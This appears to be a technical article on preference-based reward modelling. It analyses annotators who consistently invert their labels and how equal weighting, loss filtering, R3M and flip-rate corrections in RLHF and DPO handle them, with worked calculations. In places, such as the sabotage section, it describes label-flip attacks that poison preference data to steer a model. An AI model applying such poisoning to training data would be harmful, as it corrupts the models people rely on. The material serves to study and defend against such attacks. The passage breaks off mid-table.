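# Annotators who consistently invert their preferences: why equal weighting and filtering fail, and how the signal can be recovered

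## How an inverted judgment differs from a careless one

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores a piece of behaviour, such as a few seconds of a simulated robot's movement or a chatbot's answer to a question. Developers build reward models because they often cannot write a formula for what they want, although people recognise it when they see it. Developers therefore show annotators two pieces of behaviour at a time, ask which is better, and fit the model's scores to the answers. A second system, the policy, then learns to behave in ways that score highly. The annotators may be crowdworkers, experts or machines, and one data set usually combines judgments from many of them.

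Most annotators err now and then, but some report the opposite of the true preference almost every time. On a question with only two answers, these annotators are among the most useful, provided that someone notices the pattern and reverses their answers. Methods that treat all annotators alike, or that discard suspicious answers, don't recover this information.

### From comparisons to a policy

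*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual reason for asking people to compare items rather than rate them: comparison comes more naturally and yields more consistent results, partly because people don't have to share an arbitrary scale. However, each answer shows only which item won, not by how much.

The Bradley–Terry model turns such answers into scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. Every item has a hidden reward r, and the chance that an annotator prefers item A to item B depends only on the difference between the two rewards, the reward gap:

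P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1, the gap is 2 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.135), or about 0.88. An annotator who follows the model would choose A in about 88 of 100 such comparisons. If the rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between rewards.

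Fitting the reward model reverses this process, using maximum likelihood to find the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. Training minimises a loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reported answer. If the model currently gives A a reward 2 higher than B's, a label for A adds 0.13 to the loss and a label for B adds 2.13. The push on the reward gap equals the label (1 for A, 0 for B) minus the predicted probability of A. Whoever supplied it, a label that agrees with the prediction therefore widens the gap with a force of 0.12, while one that contradicts it narrows the gap with a force of 0.88.

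When the list of items is fixed, each item can have its own score. A neural network instead computes scores from features, so one comparison also shifts the scores of items that nobody has compared. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses such a network for control tasks. The reward for a clip of movement is the sum of the rewards for its time steps, so the network learns to score single time steps from judgments about whole clips.

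Training a policy on a reward of this kind is called preference-based reinforcement learning. Hosseini and colleagues build on PEBBLE, a 2021 method that works in a loop. The agent acts, annotators compare clips of its behaviour, the program refits the reward model, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of the learned reward. The adjusted policy then produces the next clips, so a mistake in the reward changes the behaviour that annotators see later, and therefore the data available for correcting the mistake.

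Language-model developers apply the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where annotators compare two responses to one prompt and the language model is the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used alternative, has no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It still has an implicit reward, which *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives as a constant times the logarithm of the trained model's probability for the response divided by a reference model's probability for it. A reversed label in DPO therefore pushes the language model directly towards the worse response.

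### Reliable, random and inverting annotators

The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for the person answering. A small extension supplies one by multiplying the reward gap by a number β, the annotator's rationality coefficient:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets β range from −1 to 1. At 1 the annotator follows the ordinary model, at 0 the annotator answers at random, and at −1 the annotator follows the model with every reward negated. If the rewards of two items differ by 2, these three annotators would choose the better item in 88, 50 and 12 of 100 comparisons, respectively. An annotator is called reliable if β is positive, random if it is zero and inverting if it is negative. Reliable annotators still make mistakes, and in this example the one at β = 1 picks the worse item 12 times in 100.

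Jin and colleagues interpret the magnitude of the coefficient as the annotator's accuracy and its sign as trustworthiness, so a large negative value describes an expert whose answers are reversed. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues had already used a signed coefficient of this type for image labels in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009). Their most negative value describes a labeller who can tell the two classes apart perfectly and always reports the wrong one.

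Other work describes annotators by their probability of answering correctly, which is 1 for a faithful annotator, one half for a random one and 0 for a fully inverting one. Some models leave out probabilities below one half. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011), for example, describes a crowd made up only of "hammers", who are always right, and "spammers", who are right half the time. Many papers call inverting annotators adversarial or malicious, which assumes a motive that can't be inferred from the labels.

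Sporadic noise is a different problem, in which wrong labels are scattered across comparisons and annotators, and no annotator is wrong more often than right. According to *When Human Preferences Flip*, existing robust versions of DPO assume either that every label has the same chance of being flipped or that errors are sparse. It is more realistic to assume that harder comparisons produce more errors. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), the task is to judge which of two preferences is stronger. Simulated flips become more likely as the two preferences get closer in strength, so few clear cases are flipped.

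Unlike a careless annotator, who errs most on hard comparisons, an inverting annotator errs most on easy ones, where the reward gap is large. At a gap of 0.2, an annotator with β = 1 is wrong 45% of the time and one with β = −1 is wrong 55% of the time, a difference that is hard to detect in a small sample. At a gap of 3, the error rates are 5% and 95%.

An annotator who stops reading and clicks at random is still right half the time on balanced pairs, and even less effort would not lower that figure. Answers that are nearly always wrong must correlate with the truth, though the annotator need not know the truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, the tendency to find longer answers more helpful, among the known problems of preference data. In a data set where the longer answer is usually worse, a person who always picks the longer answer would look like an inverter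 without having any view on quality. Reversing that person's labels would help on those data but could mislead on others.

### How an annotator comes to invert

The usual explanations for bad labels mostly account for random errors. Shejole and colleagues list insufficient domain knowledge, too little time or effort, and spamming for income, all of which would normally pull the coefficient towards zero. For it to fall well below zero, something must reverse the annotator's reported preferences while leaving their judgment intact.

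An annotator can invert their judgments by misreading the scale. If 1 stands for the best response and they take it for the worst, their answers are informed but consistently backwards. The same happens if they are supposed to mark the more harmful response and mark the more acceptable one instead. Whitehill and colleagues allow for such mistakes when they write that a labeller may invert "either maliciously or because of a consistent misunderstanding". It is well established that people read the same question in different ways. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of behavioural research on this, and finds that inconsistency in two RLHF data sets is systematic and leans in particular directions. This falls short of wholesale inversion, but it is evidence against the assumption that human error is always evenly scattered.

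The fault could equally lie in the software. If one version of the labelling page swapped "left" and "right" when storing answers, everyone who used it would appear to invert while doing the job properly. Machine annotators could have the same defect. Whitehill and colleagues include automatic classifiers among their labellers, and a good classifier would be a nearly perfect inverter if someone had swapped its output codes 0 and 1.

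Inversion that comes from opposed aims is harder to judge, because the annotator has made no mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose, and of caution that suits a safety-critical field but irritates in casual conversation. If a project rewards detail, an annotator who values brevity will invert its preferences on that dimension. The true preference then depends on whose preferences the project has chosen to learn. OpenAI's researchers made this choice explicitly for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that they said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, wrote the labelling instructions accordingly, and applied a "soft" rejection to candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such a screen would presumably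 remove a consistent inverter, but it would also remove a principled dissenter, and the agreement rate alone would not show which of the two a rejected candidate was.

Finally, an annotator may invert labels as sabotage. Jin and colleagues define adversarial users as those who aim to make the estimated ranking the opposite of the true one. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) separates deliberate flips from random noise caused by annotation errors and limited expert involvement. It considers attackers who can flip only a fixed number of labels and may want to steer the model towards a particular policy. Such an attacker has little reason to reverse every label and would do better to choose the flips with the most effect. Sabotage therefore need not involve consistent inversion, which is weak evidence of it. The motive does not affect the arithmetic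 that follows.

### How much information an inverted label carries

Information theory has a standard model for a source that sometimes reports the opposite of the truth. A binary symmetric channel takes in a 0 or a 1 and delivers the other symbol with a fixed probability p. Its capacity is the largest amount of information that can pass through it reliably, as *Foundations of information theory for coding theory* (2025) explains, and *On the Binary Symmetric Channel with a Transition Probability* (2023) prints the formula:

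C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain the flip is. One bit is the information gained from learning which of two equally likely answers is correct. The capacity is 1 bit at p = 0, zero at p = 0.5, and 1 bit again at p = 1, because a receiver who knows that every symbol arrives reversed can reverse it back. The curve is symmetric about p = 0.5, so labels from an annotator who is wrong 75% of the time carry as much information as labels from one who is wrong 25% of the time, 0.19 bit per label.

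Suppose four annotators are decisive, meaning that each gives the same answer every time they see the same pair, and each labels the same number of separate comparisons. Three are always right and the fourth is always inverted, so 25% of the labels are wrong. A learner that ignores who gave each label gets 0.19 bit per label. A learner that identifies the fourth annotator and drops those labels gets a full bit from each of the others, an average of 0.75 bit across all the labels. A learner that knows that the fourth annotator always inverts gets a full bit from every label. The table adds three other crowds for comparison. All its figures are original calculations from the standard formula for invented crowds, not measurements.

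| Crowd of four annotators | Wrong labels | Names ignored | Fourth annotator dropped | Every annotator's error rate known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three always right, one always inverted | 25% | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Three always right, one random | 12.5% | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All four wrong on a random quarter of labels | 25% | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Three wrong 10% of the time, one wrong 90% | 30% | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

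(Bits per label collected.)

The first and third crowds have the same share of wrong labels, so they are worth the same to a learner that doesn't know who gave each label. When a quarter of everybody's labels are wrong at random, knowing who gave each label adds nothing, and dropping an annotator only loses data. When one annotator is responsible for all the errors, that knowledge makes the labels worth five times as much. Dropping an annotator is the right policy in the second crowd, because the random annotator's labels contain no information. The last row relaxes the assumption that annotators are perfectly consistent, which shrinks the amounts but doesn't change their order.

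In general, capacity depends on how errors are distributed across annotators. Pooling labels from one annotator with a 0% error rate and another with a 100% error rate produces a source that looks mediocre, even though each annotator's labels are perfectly informative. *On the Binary Symmetric Channel with a Transition Probability* studies a related problem in communications, where a channel's error rate varies, and compares receivers with and without information about the channel's current state. That information helps in some of the paper's settings and makes a negligible difference in others. Knowing which annotator gave each label helps most when their error rates are far apart, and the gap is largest between an inverter and a faithful annotator.

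Learning the signs takes little information by comparison. Each decisive annotator has one of two signs, so the uncertainty is at most one bit per annotator, no matter how many labels they supply. With 1,000 labels from four annotators, a learner that doesn't know the signs at the start loses at most 4 bits out of 1,000. This bounds the loss but doesn't provide a way to recover it. If the four annotators label unrelated comparisons, 16 complete sets of answers fit the data equally well, one for each pattern of signs, and selecting the right set requires one independently known answer per annotator. Overlapping comparisons, or a reward model that links them, can eliminate most of the 16 from the labels alone, but cannot distinguish between the last two, which are mirror images of each other.

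The extra information in an inverter's labels may not improve the finished reward model, because the reliable annotators may already provide enough to rank behaviour correctly. Hosseini and colleagues tested a method that can invert labels on a simulated walking task with five annotators. In one comparison, they kept two reliable and two random annotators and made the fifth either random or inverting. With 500 comparisons in total, the policy's final score was 263 when the fifth was random and 533 when the fifth was inverting. Across the four pairs of crowds they could match in this way, the inverter's average advantage over a random annotator was 98 points at 500 comparisons and 36 at 1,000, and it had disappeared by 3,000. The exact sizes are uncertain, because each setting had only five runs and one of the four pairs showed no gain with few comparisons, but it is plausible that an inverter's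 labels help most when labels are scarce.

Any filter that discards an inverting annotator's labels therefore also discards the information in them. How much this loss matters depends on how many comparisons the reliable annotators supply, whether those comparisons cover the same behaviour as the inverter's, and how consistently the inverter inverts. The question is under which of these conditions assigning the inverter a negative sign produces a better reward model than leaving the inverter out, given the risk of getting the sign wrong.

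## What equal weighting does to the learned reward

Developers usually train a reward model with equal weighting, fitting one model to all the comparisons and ignoring who gave each label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, and adds that real data often violate these assumptions. A model that averages over people also can't use the fact that one person's habits, of which consistent inversion is an extreme case, carry over from one label to the next. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) calls this persistent annotator identity.

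### The gap that a mixed pool produces

Suppose again that item A's true reward is 2 higher than item B's, so a reliable annotator picks A with probability 0.88 and an inverter with probability 0.12. If three reliable annotators and one inverter label this pair equally often, the share of labels for A approaches (3 × 0.88 + 0.12) / 4, or 0.69.

The fit depends only on this share. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the result for DPO, and it holds equally for a reward model trained with the same logistic loss. If a share q of the labels favours A, the loss is lowest when

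learned gap = ln(q / (1 − q))

At q = 0.69 the learned gap is 0.80, 40% of the true gap. Training settles there because the 69% of labels that widen the gap, with a force of 0.31 each, balance the 31% that narrow it, with a force of 0.69 each.

Other pools need only a small change of notation. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the probability of choosing A as (1 + g) / 2, where g = tanh(gap / 2), because reversing a label simply changes the sign of g. Inverters therefore cancel reliable annotators one for one, and random annotators add nothing in either direction. If m is the share of reliable annotators minus the share of inverting ones, then

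q = (1 + m × g) / 2, and learned gap = ln((1 + m × g) / (1 − m × g))

For a true gap of 2, g is 0.76. The table applies the formula to five crowds; its figures are calculations, not measurements.

| Crowd of four annotators | m | Share of labels for A | Learned gap | Limit as the true gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reliable | 1 | 0.88 | 2.00 | none |
| Three reliable, one random | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 1.95 |
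| Three reliable, one inverting | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Two reliable, two inverting | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One reliable, three inverting | −0.5 | 0.31 | −0.80 | −1.10 |

The last column follows from g never exceeding 1. With a quarter of the labels inverted, the odds in favour of A can't exceed 3 to 1, because even if A is so much better that the reliable annotators always choose it, the inverter always chooses B. The learned gap for the pair therefore can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10, however large the true gap is.

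A Bradley–Terry model can account for disagreement about a pair only by treating the two items as nearly equal. The inverter disagrees most consistently about the clearest pairs, so their reward gaps shrink the most. With one inverter in four annotators, true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 become 0.47, 0.80 and 1.05. Scaling every reward by the same positive number would leave the ranking of behaviour unchanged, but this compression is uneven, so a very good item looks only slightly better than a good one.

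### What survives when everyone judges the same pairs

When annotators judge the same pairs and labels are plentiful, a minority of inverters shrinks the learned reward gap for a pair but does not reverse it. The learned gap has the same sign as the true gap whenever m is positive.

The same is true of a whole ranking under somewhat stricter conditions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem for the ideal case in which every item has its own score, pairs are drawn at random from a fixed set of items, and labels are unlimited. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks items by their Borda score, the average probability that an item beats a randomly drawn rival. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a version for data in which annotators differ in ways not included in the model's input. If a quarter of the pool inverts, an item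 with a Borda score of s among reliable annotators has a score of 0.25 + 0.5s in the pool. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.70 and 0.55, closer together but in the same order.

Equal weighting can therefore work well on a large data set with few inverters. Shejole and colleagues compared ranking methods on FaceAge, a data set in which 4,091 crowdworkers made about 250,000 judgments about which of two faces was older. Its creators had already removed workers who failed test questions where the two faces differed greatly in age. Plain Bradley–Terry ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.2% for the best method that estimates each worker's reliability.

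More data does not help when accurate and inverted annotators balance out. In a simulation by the same researchers, 500 workers had reliabilities spread evenly from −1 to 1, so positive and negative coefficients roughly cancelled. Plain Bradley–Terry ranked the 100 items poorly at every data size from 2,000 to 100,000 comparisons. Most projects should expect a much better crowd than this one.

The ranking can also go wrong with a minority of inverters if annotators compare only some of the pairs. Suppose item A is better than a base item by 6, and three other items form a chain above the same base, each better than the one below by 1. Annotators compare A only with the base, and each item in the chain only with its neighbours. With a quarter of the labels inverted, the fit puts A 1.09 above the base and the top of the chain 3 × 0.47, or 1.41, above it, so it ranks the top of the chain over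 A, although A is better by 3. Gaps along a chain can add up to more than the 1.10 ceiling because the ceiling applies only to a pair whose gap depends on its own labels alone. More labels on the same pairs would not correct the ranking, because the fit compresses large gaps more than small ones, but comparing A directly with the top of the chain would help.

### The cost in labels

Even where the direction survives, it takes more labels to establish. With n labels on one pair, the standard error of the observed share is √(q(1 − q) / n). If the share must lie three standard errors from one half before anyone trusts the direction, the number of labels needed is

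n = 9 × q(1 − q) / (q − 0.5)²

For a true gap of 2, this takes about 7 labels if all annotators are reliable, 19 if one in four is random, and 53 if one in four inverts. The inverter therefore raises the number of labels needed about eightfold. Dropping that annotator's labels would instead raise the number collected by only a third, to about 9. The increase from an inverter depends on the gap. It is about fourfold for nearly equal items and more than eightfold for clearer pairs, which reliable annotators can settle with very few labels.

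Most projects can't afford 53 labels per pair. With five labels from randomly chosen members of the mixed pool, the majority favours the worse item 18% of the time, compared with 1.4% if all five labels come from reliable annotators. A single label from the mixed pool is wrong 31% of the time, compared with 12% for one from a reliable annotator.

A gap of 2 is also larger than is typical in language-model data, where both responses often come from the same model and are of similar quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates that annotators would label about 67.5% of such pairs correctly if the product of their ability coefficient and the spread of rewards were 1. If one annotator in four inverted their preferences, the figure would fall to 59%.

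The FaceAge experiments are consistent with this account. Shejole and colleagues added several kinds of simulated bad workers, including inverting ones, until they made up 44.4% of the crowd, and the accuracy of plain Bradley–Terry dropped substantially. If the original workers were fully reliable and all the added ones inverted, m would be 0.11, which is still positive, so unlimited labels would give the right order. But the number of labels needed for a close pair grows with 1 / m², so it would be 81 times the number needed with a fully reliable crowd, and a data set of fixed size can't supply that many.

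Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, a practice that Halpern and colleagues describe as common in prominent alignment projects. If all four annotators in the example label every pair and a coin toss settles ties, the vote favours A with probability 0.84 and the learned gap rises from 0.80 to 1.66. This recovers much of the lost gap, but it requires four labels for every pair.

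### When annotators label different pairs

Voting is impossible if each comparison goes to a single annotator, but this arrangement lets the same budget cover more behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues use it in their control tasks, giving each simulated annotator a separate set of pairs so that no method can outvote the inverter on a shared pair.

If each item has its own score and only the inverter has compared A with B, the share of labels for A is 0.12 and the learned gap is −2, so the true gap is fully reversed instead of shrunk. Labels on unrelated items can't correct the reversal, and the fit assigns as much confidence to this pair as to any pair that a reliable annotator judged.

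How often inverters supply most of the labels on a pair depends on how the project assigns the work. If one annotator in four is an inverter and assignment is random, this happens 25% of the time for pairs with one label, 16% for pairs with three and 2% for pairs with ten. More labels per pair therefore reduce the problem under random assignment, but not when work is assigned by language, subject or working hours. If one person labels all the medical questions and misreads the scale, further medical questions only strengthen the reversed preference.

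Hosseini and colleagues point out that when a neural network learns the reward, fitting one annotator's comparisons also changes the predicted reward of behaviour that only other annotators have judged. For example, if the reward depends only on walking speed and every pair differs by one unit of speed, the network has only one number to learn, the reward gap within a pair, so it makes no difference who labelled which pair. If the true gap is 2 and a quarter of the labels are inverted, the network learns a gap of 0.80 for every pair. Compared with separate scores, this raises the gap on the inverter's pairs from −2 to 0.80 and lowers it on everyone else's from 2 to 0.80.

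Sharing helps less if the inverter's pairs differ in a quality that is constant within everyone else's pairs. Suppose speed and smoothness are each worth 2 per unit, the reliable annotators' clips differ only in speed, and the inverter's clips differ only in smoothness. A linear reward model then learns a weight of 2 for speed and −2 for smoothness. If a new clip is one unit faster and two units smoother than another, the model scores it 2 lower when it should score it 6 higher. Nobody has judged that pair, and the error extends to any behaviour in which smoothness matters.

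Real networks fall somewhere between these two cases. Hosseini and colleagues call the coupling a mechanism of optimisation, which doesn't guarantee that the data determine the right reward, and they note that the amount of signal passing between annotators depends on the reward model and the data. Shared parameters can even cause errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a fitted linear reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. The same parameters determine the difference in reward for every pair, so strong patterns in other comparisons can outweigh the unanimous one. The proof relies on constructed examples and doesn't show how often this happens, but it means that a reliable majority on a pair doesn't guarantee the right ranking when the pair shares parameters with others.

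### When the learned reward chooses the next comparisons

Training a policy on a reward model can magnify a small error in the reward. In the standard RLHF objective, as Halpern and colleagues set it out, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by the exponential of its reward times a strength setting. If the better response's learned reward minus the worse one's is −0.5 when it should be positive, a strength of 10 multiplies the odds of the worse response over the better one by e⁵, or about 148. If the gap has shrunk but is still positive, it pushes the policy in the right direction with less force.

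In the PEBBLE loop, unlike with a fixed data set, the damage carries over into the next batch of clips. If the inverter happens to judge most of the early clips in which a simulated robot begins to lift itself off the floor, the reward model learns to score staying down higher. The policy then stops producing attempts to get up, and the next batch consists of clips of the robot lying on the floor in slightly different positions.

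Those clips are hard to learn from because their true rewards are nearly equal. At a gap of 0.2, the pool with one inverter in four is right only 52% of the time. By the three-standard-error rule, finding which clip in one such pair is better would take about 3,600 labels, compared with 53 at a gap of 2. Hosseini and colleagues' largest budget for the walking task is 5,000 comparisons for all of training. A shared network combines evidence across similar pairs and so needs fewer labels for each, but new batches no longer include the comparison between standing up and lying down, which would expose the mistake.

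The loop can also correct itself. A policy that pursues an overrated behaviour produces many clips of it, and with random assignment three quarters of them go to reliable annotators. If those clips are compared with better ones, the new labels lower the inflated score. This requires the policy to still produce some good behaviour and enough of the budget to remain. Tasks with sparse success are the most vulnerable, because an untrained policy rarely produces a successful clip. On one such task, Hosseini and colleagues found that equally weighted training with one inverter in four made almost no progress.

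## Why filtering, down-weighting and noise correction do not recover the signal

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 benchmark in which corrupting 10% of the comparisons badly damaged preference-based reinforcement learning. *When Human Preferences Flip* cites a language-model experiment in which a 10% increase in flipped labels could reduce performance by 30%. Results like these led researchers to develop robust training methods, several of which appeared in 2024. Most target sporadic noise and reduce the damage it does.

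Most of these methods can't make use of an inverting annotator because they treat a label based only on the two items, the answer given and the current reward model's prediction. If a reliable annotator and an inverter both report that A is better than B, their labels differ only in who gave them, so both get the same treatment, although one should be kept and the other reversed.

### Filtering by loss

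RIME, a 2024 method for training simulated robots from a limited number of comparisons, drops labels whose loss is too high. It relies on evidence that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so wrong labels tend to have higher losses than correct ones early in training.

The threshold comes from a short derivation. Suppose every correct label has a loss of at most ρ. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the wrong answer. A wrong label therefore has a loss of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is roughly −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. RIME adds a tolerance:

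lower threshold = −ln ρ + αρ + c × s

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels trusted at the last update, α is 0.5, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and c falls from 3 to 1 during training. RIME includes the tolerance because a changing policy produces unfamiliar behaviour, on which even correct labels can have high losses. If ρ is 0.1 and there is no tolerance, the threshold is 2.35, so RIME drops a label if the model assigns it a probability below about 0.095.

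RIME also reverses any label whose loss exceeds a fixed upper threshold of 3 ln 10, or about 6.91. At that loss, the model gives the label a probability of 0.001, so a label is reversed only if the model predicts a reward gap of more than 6.9 in the opposite direction. Such gaps can occur in control tasks, where the reward of a clip is a sum over many time steps. But the reversed label then agrees with a prediction that is already above 99.9%, so its gradient with respect to the gap is smaller than 0.001 and it changes the model very little.

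Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report that reversal helped. With 30% of labels wrong, adding the upper threshold to the rest of the method raised the score on a walking task from 693 to 741 and the success rate on a button-pressing task from 51% to 80%. They ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely between runs, so chance could explain part of the difference.

The evidence for the whole method is stronger. At the same error rate, RIME scored 741 on the walking task and succeeded on 59% of attempts at a hammering task, while PEBBLE without a filter scored 431 and succeeded on 9%. A simpler filter, which drops the labels with the highest losses, up to 30% of the total, scored 572 and succeeded on 38%. Label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain, did no better than PEBBLE without a filter. In these tests, a program flipped each correct label independently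 with a fixed probability, so the errors were not tied to any annotator.

RIME also worked with labels from real people. Five students with no background in robotics judged clips of a simulated one-legged robot, and nearly 40% of their 100 labels disagreed with a reward function that experts wrote. The robot still learned to do consecutive backflips. A pooled error rate of 40% could come from five people who are each wrong 40% of the time, or from three who are always right and two who are always wrong, and RIME has no way of using that difference.

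The filter assumes that correct labels have low losses, which is true only where the model is already right. An inverter's answers follow as regular a pattern as a reliable annotator's, so if an inverter labelled most comparisons of one kind, the network can learn the reversed preference there as easily as it learns the true preference elsewhere. The few correct labels of that kind then have high losses, and the filter removes them. To give the reward model a better start, RIME first trains it to predict a novelty bonus, which measures how far a state is from others the robot has visited. This steadies early training but contains no information about what people prefer.

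Later filters use more than one reward model. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two, each of which reviews the comparisons the other selected, and TREND uses three, according to Hosseini and colleagues. Using several models protects against the accidental errors of a single network, but they all learn from the same labels, so an inverter can teach them all the same error. Other systematic errors also seem to make filters less effective. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested errors that depend on particular features of the behaviour, and a leading noise-robust method deteriorated significantly in some settings.

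### What a filter does to 1,000 labels

Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of pairs, and we have 1,000 labels, each on a different pair. Reliable annotators supplied 750 of the labels, all correct, and an inverter supplied 250, all wrong. If the model's errors are independent of who labelled each pair, the reliable annotators agree with the model on 600 pairs and disagree on 150. The inverter agrees with the model only when the model is wrong, which happens on 50 pairs, and disagrees on the other 200.

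Keeping only the labels that agree with the model leaves 650, of which 50 are wrong. This lowers the error rate from 25% to 7.7%. But on the 200 pairs where the model is wrong, the filter removes all 150 correct labels and keeps all 50 wrong ones, so the only labels left on those pairs agree with the model's mistakes.

If the developer reverses every label that disagrees with the model, all 1,000 labels remain in the data set. But they now match the model's own predictions, 800 right and 200 wrong, which the developer could have produced without hiring annotators.

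| Treatment | Labels left | Wrong labels | Correct labels where the model errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 250 | 150 |
| Keep labels that agree with the model | 650 | 50 | 0 |
| Reverse labels that disagree with the model | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Drop the inverter by name | 750 | 0 | 150 |
| Reverse the inverter's labels by name | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |

If the same 250 errors are instead spread evenly over all the annotators, the model is still right on 800 pairs, of which 600 have correct labels and 200 have wrong ones. It is wrong on the other 200 pairs, of which 150 have correct labels and 50 have wrong ones. These counts are the same as before, so a rule based only on agreement with the model cannot distinguish a group with one inverter from a group in which everyone is slightly careless.

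Knowing who gave each label distinguishes a consistent inverter from errors scattered across all annotators. If four annotators, one of them an inverter, gave 250 labels each, each reliable annotator would agree with the model on 200 labels and the inverter would agree on 50. If the same number of disagreements were spread evenly, each annotator would agree with the model on about 162.

Real filters are less strict than the one in this example. At a threshold of 2.35, RIME would discard a correct label only where the model gives the right answer a probability below 0.095, so correct labels can still fix the model's smaller mistakes. But the same threshold also keeps many of the inverter's labels. For example, a label that contradicts a predicted gap of 2 has a loss of 2.13 and would stay in the data.

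### Diluting or capping suspect labels

Other methods keep every label but limit the damage any one can do. MCP (2024) uses mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and their labels. According to Hosseini and colleagues, this dilutes individual corrupted labels and makes better use of a small number of comparisons.

Dilution helps against an isolated error because correct labels surround it, but it can't remove a consistent bias. If 69% of the labels on a pair favour A, blending those labels with one another makes each one less certain but leaves their average at 69%, so the learned gap stays at 0.80, as under equal weighting.

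Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, adds an offset δ to each comparison:

P(reported answer) = σ(gap + δ)

The gap here is the predicted reward of the reported winner minus that of the reported loser. With a large enough offset, the model can account for a surprising label without changing the reward. Each unit of offset adds a penalty λ to the loss, so only labels that fit badly receive one. The best offset has a simple formula:

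δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − gap, 0)

Whenever this offset is above zero, the probability of the reported answer is exactly 1 − λ, and the label pushes the gap with a force of λ. For example, a label that contradicts a predicted gap of 2 normally pushes with a force of 0.88, but setting λ to 0.2 reduces this to 0.2. R3M therefore caps the force of a suspect label but never reverses it.

The cap works well on a pair that three reliable annotators and one inverter have each labelled the same number of times. At λ = 0.2, the learned gap rises from 0.80 to 2.3, slightly above the true gap. But on a pair that only the inverter has labelled, most labels favour the worse item, so the cap applies mainly to the few labels that favour the better one. The learned gap goes from −2 to −3.6, strengthening the reversed preference.

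Bukharin and colleagues cite malicious annotators as one reason for developing R3M, such as people who label hate speech as acceptable in training data for a content moderation system. But their guarantee that R3M recovers the true reward holds only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the data set. The error bound contains a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of comparisons that need an offset and n is the total number of comparisons. If an inverter supplies a quarter of the labels, s/n stays at 0.25 however many labels the project collects.

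One test of R3M comes fairly close to inversion. It flips the labels of the clearest pairs in each batch, which are the ones an inverter most often gets wrong. The number flipped is the batch size raised to a power between one third and two thirds, so a batch of 64 would contain between 4 and 16 flips. R3M did better than standard training on all three control tasks under this noise and two other kinds. The test supports using R3M against a limited number of glaring errors, but it chose which labels to flip by reward gap and did not link them to a particular annotator.

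### Correcting for an error rate

A developer who knows how often labels flip can correct for the flips without finding out which labels they affected. Suppose an annotator first forms a preference for A with probability p, and something then flips the recorded answer with probability ε. The share of labels for A is ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which rearranges to

p = (share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Provably Robust DPO (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) builds this kind of correction into DPO, assuming one known flip rate, ε, for the whole data set. According to *When Human Preferences Flip*, DPO scales each label's gradient by 1 minus the predicted probability of the reported answer, and the correction adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to that factor. cDPO, a 2023 variant by Eric Mitchell, instead subtracts ε, which makes training more conservative but does not undo the bias. With ε at 0.25, cDPO would shrink the learned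 gap in the mixed pool further, from 0.80 to 0.39.

The formula in Provably Robust DPO also works for flip rates above one half. At ε = 1 the added term is −1, so the force becomes minus the predicted probability of the reported answer, which is the force the opposite label would produce. If the developer uses a rate of 1 for the inverter and 0 for everyone else, the correction exactly inverts the inverter's labels and leaves the others unchanged.

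A single pooled rate of 0.25 has a quite different effect, even though it is the correct average when one annotator in four inverts. The table shows the corrected probability that A is preferred when the true probability is 0.88.

| Who labelled the pair | Share of labels for A | Pooled rate of 0.25 | Separate rate for each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equally often | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
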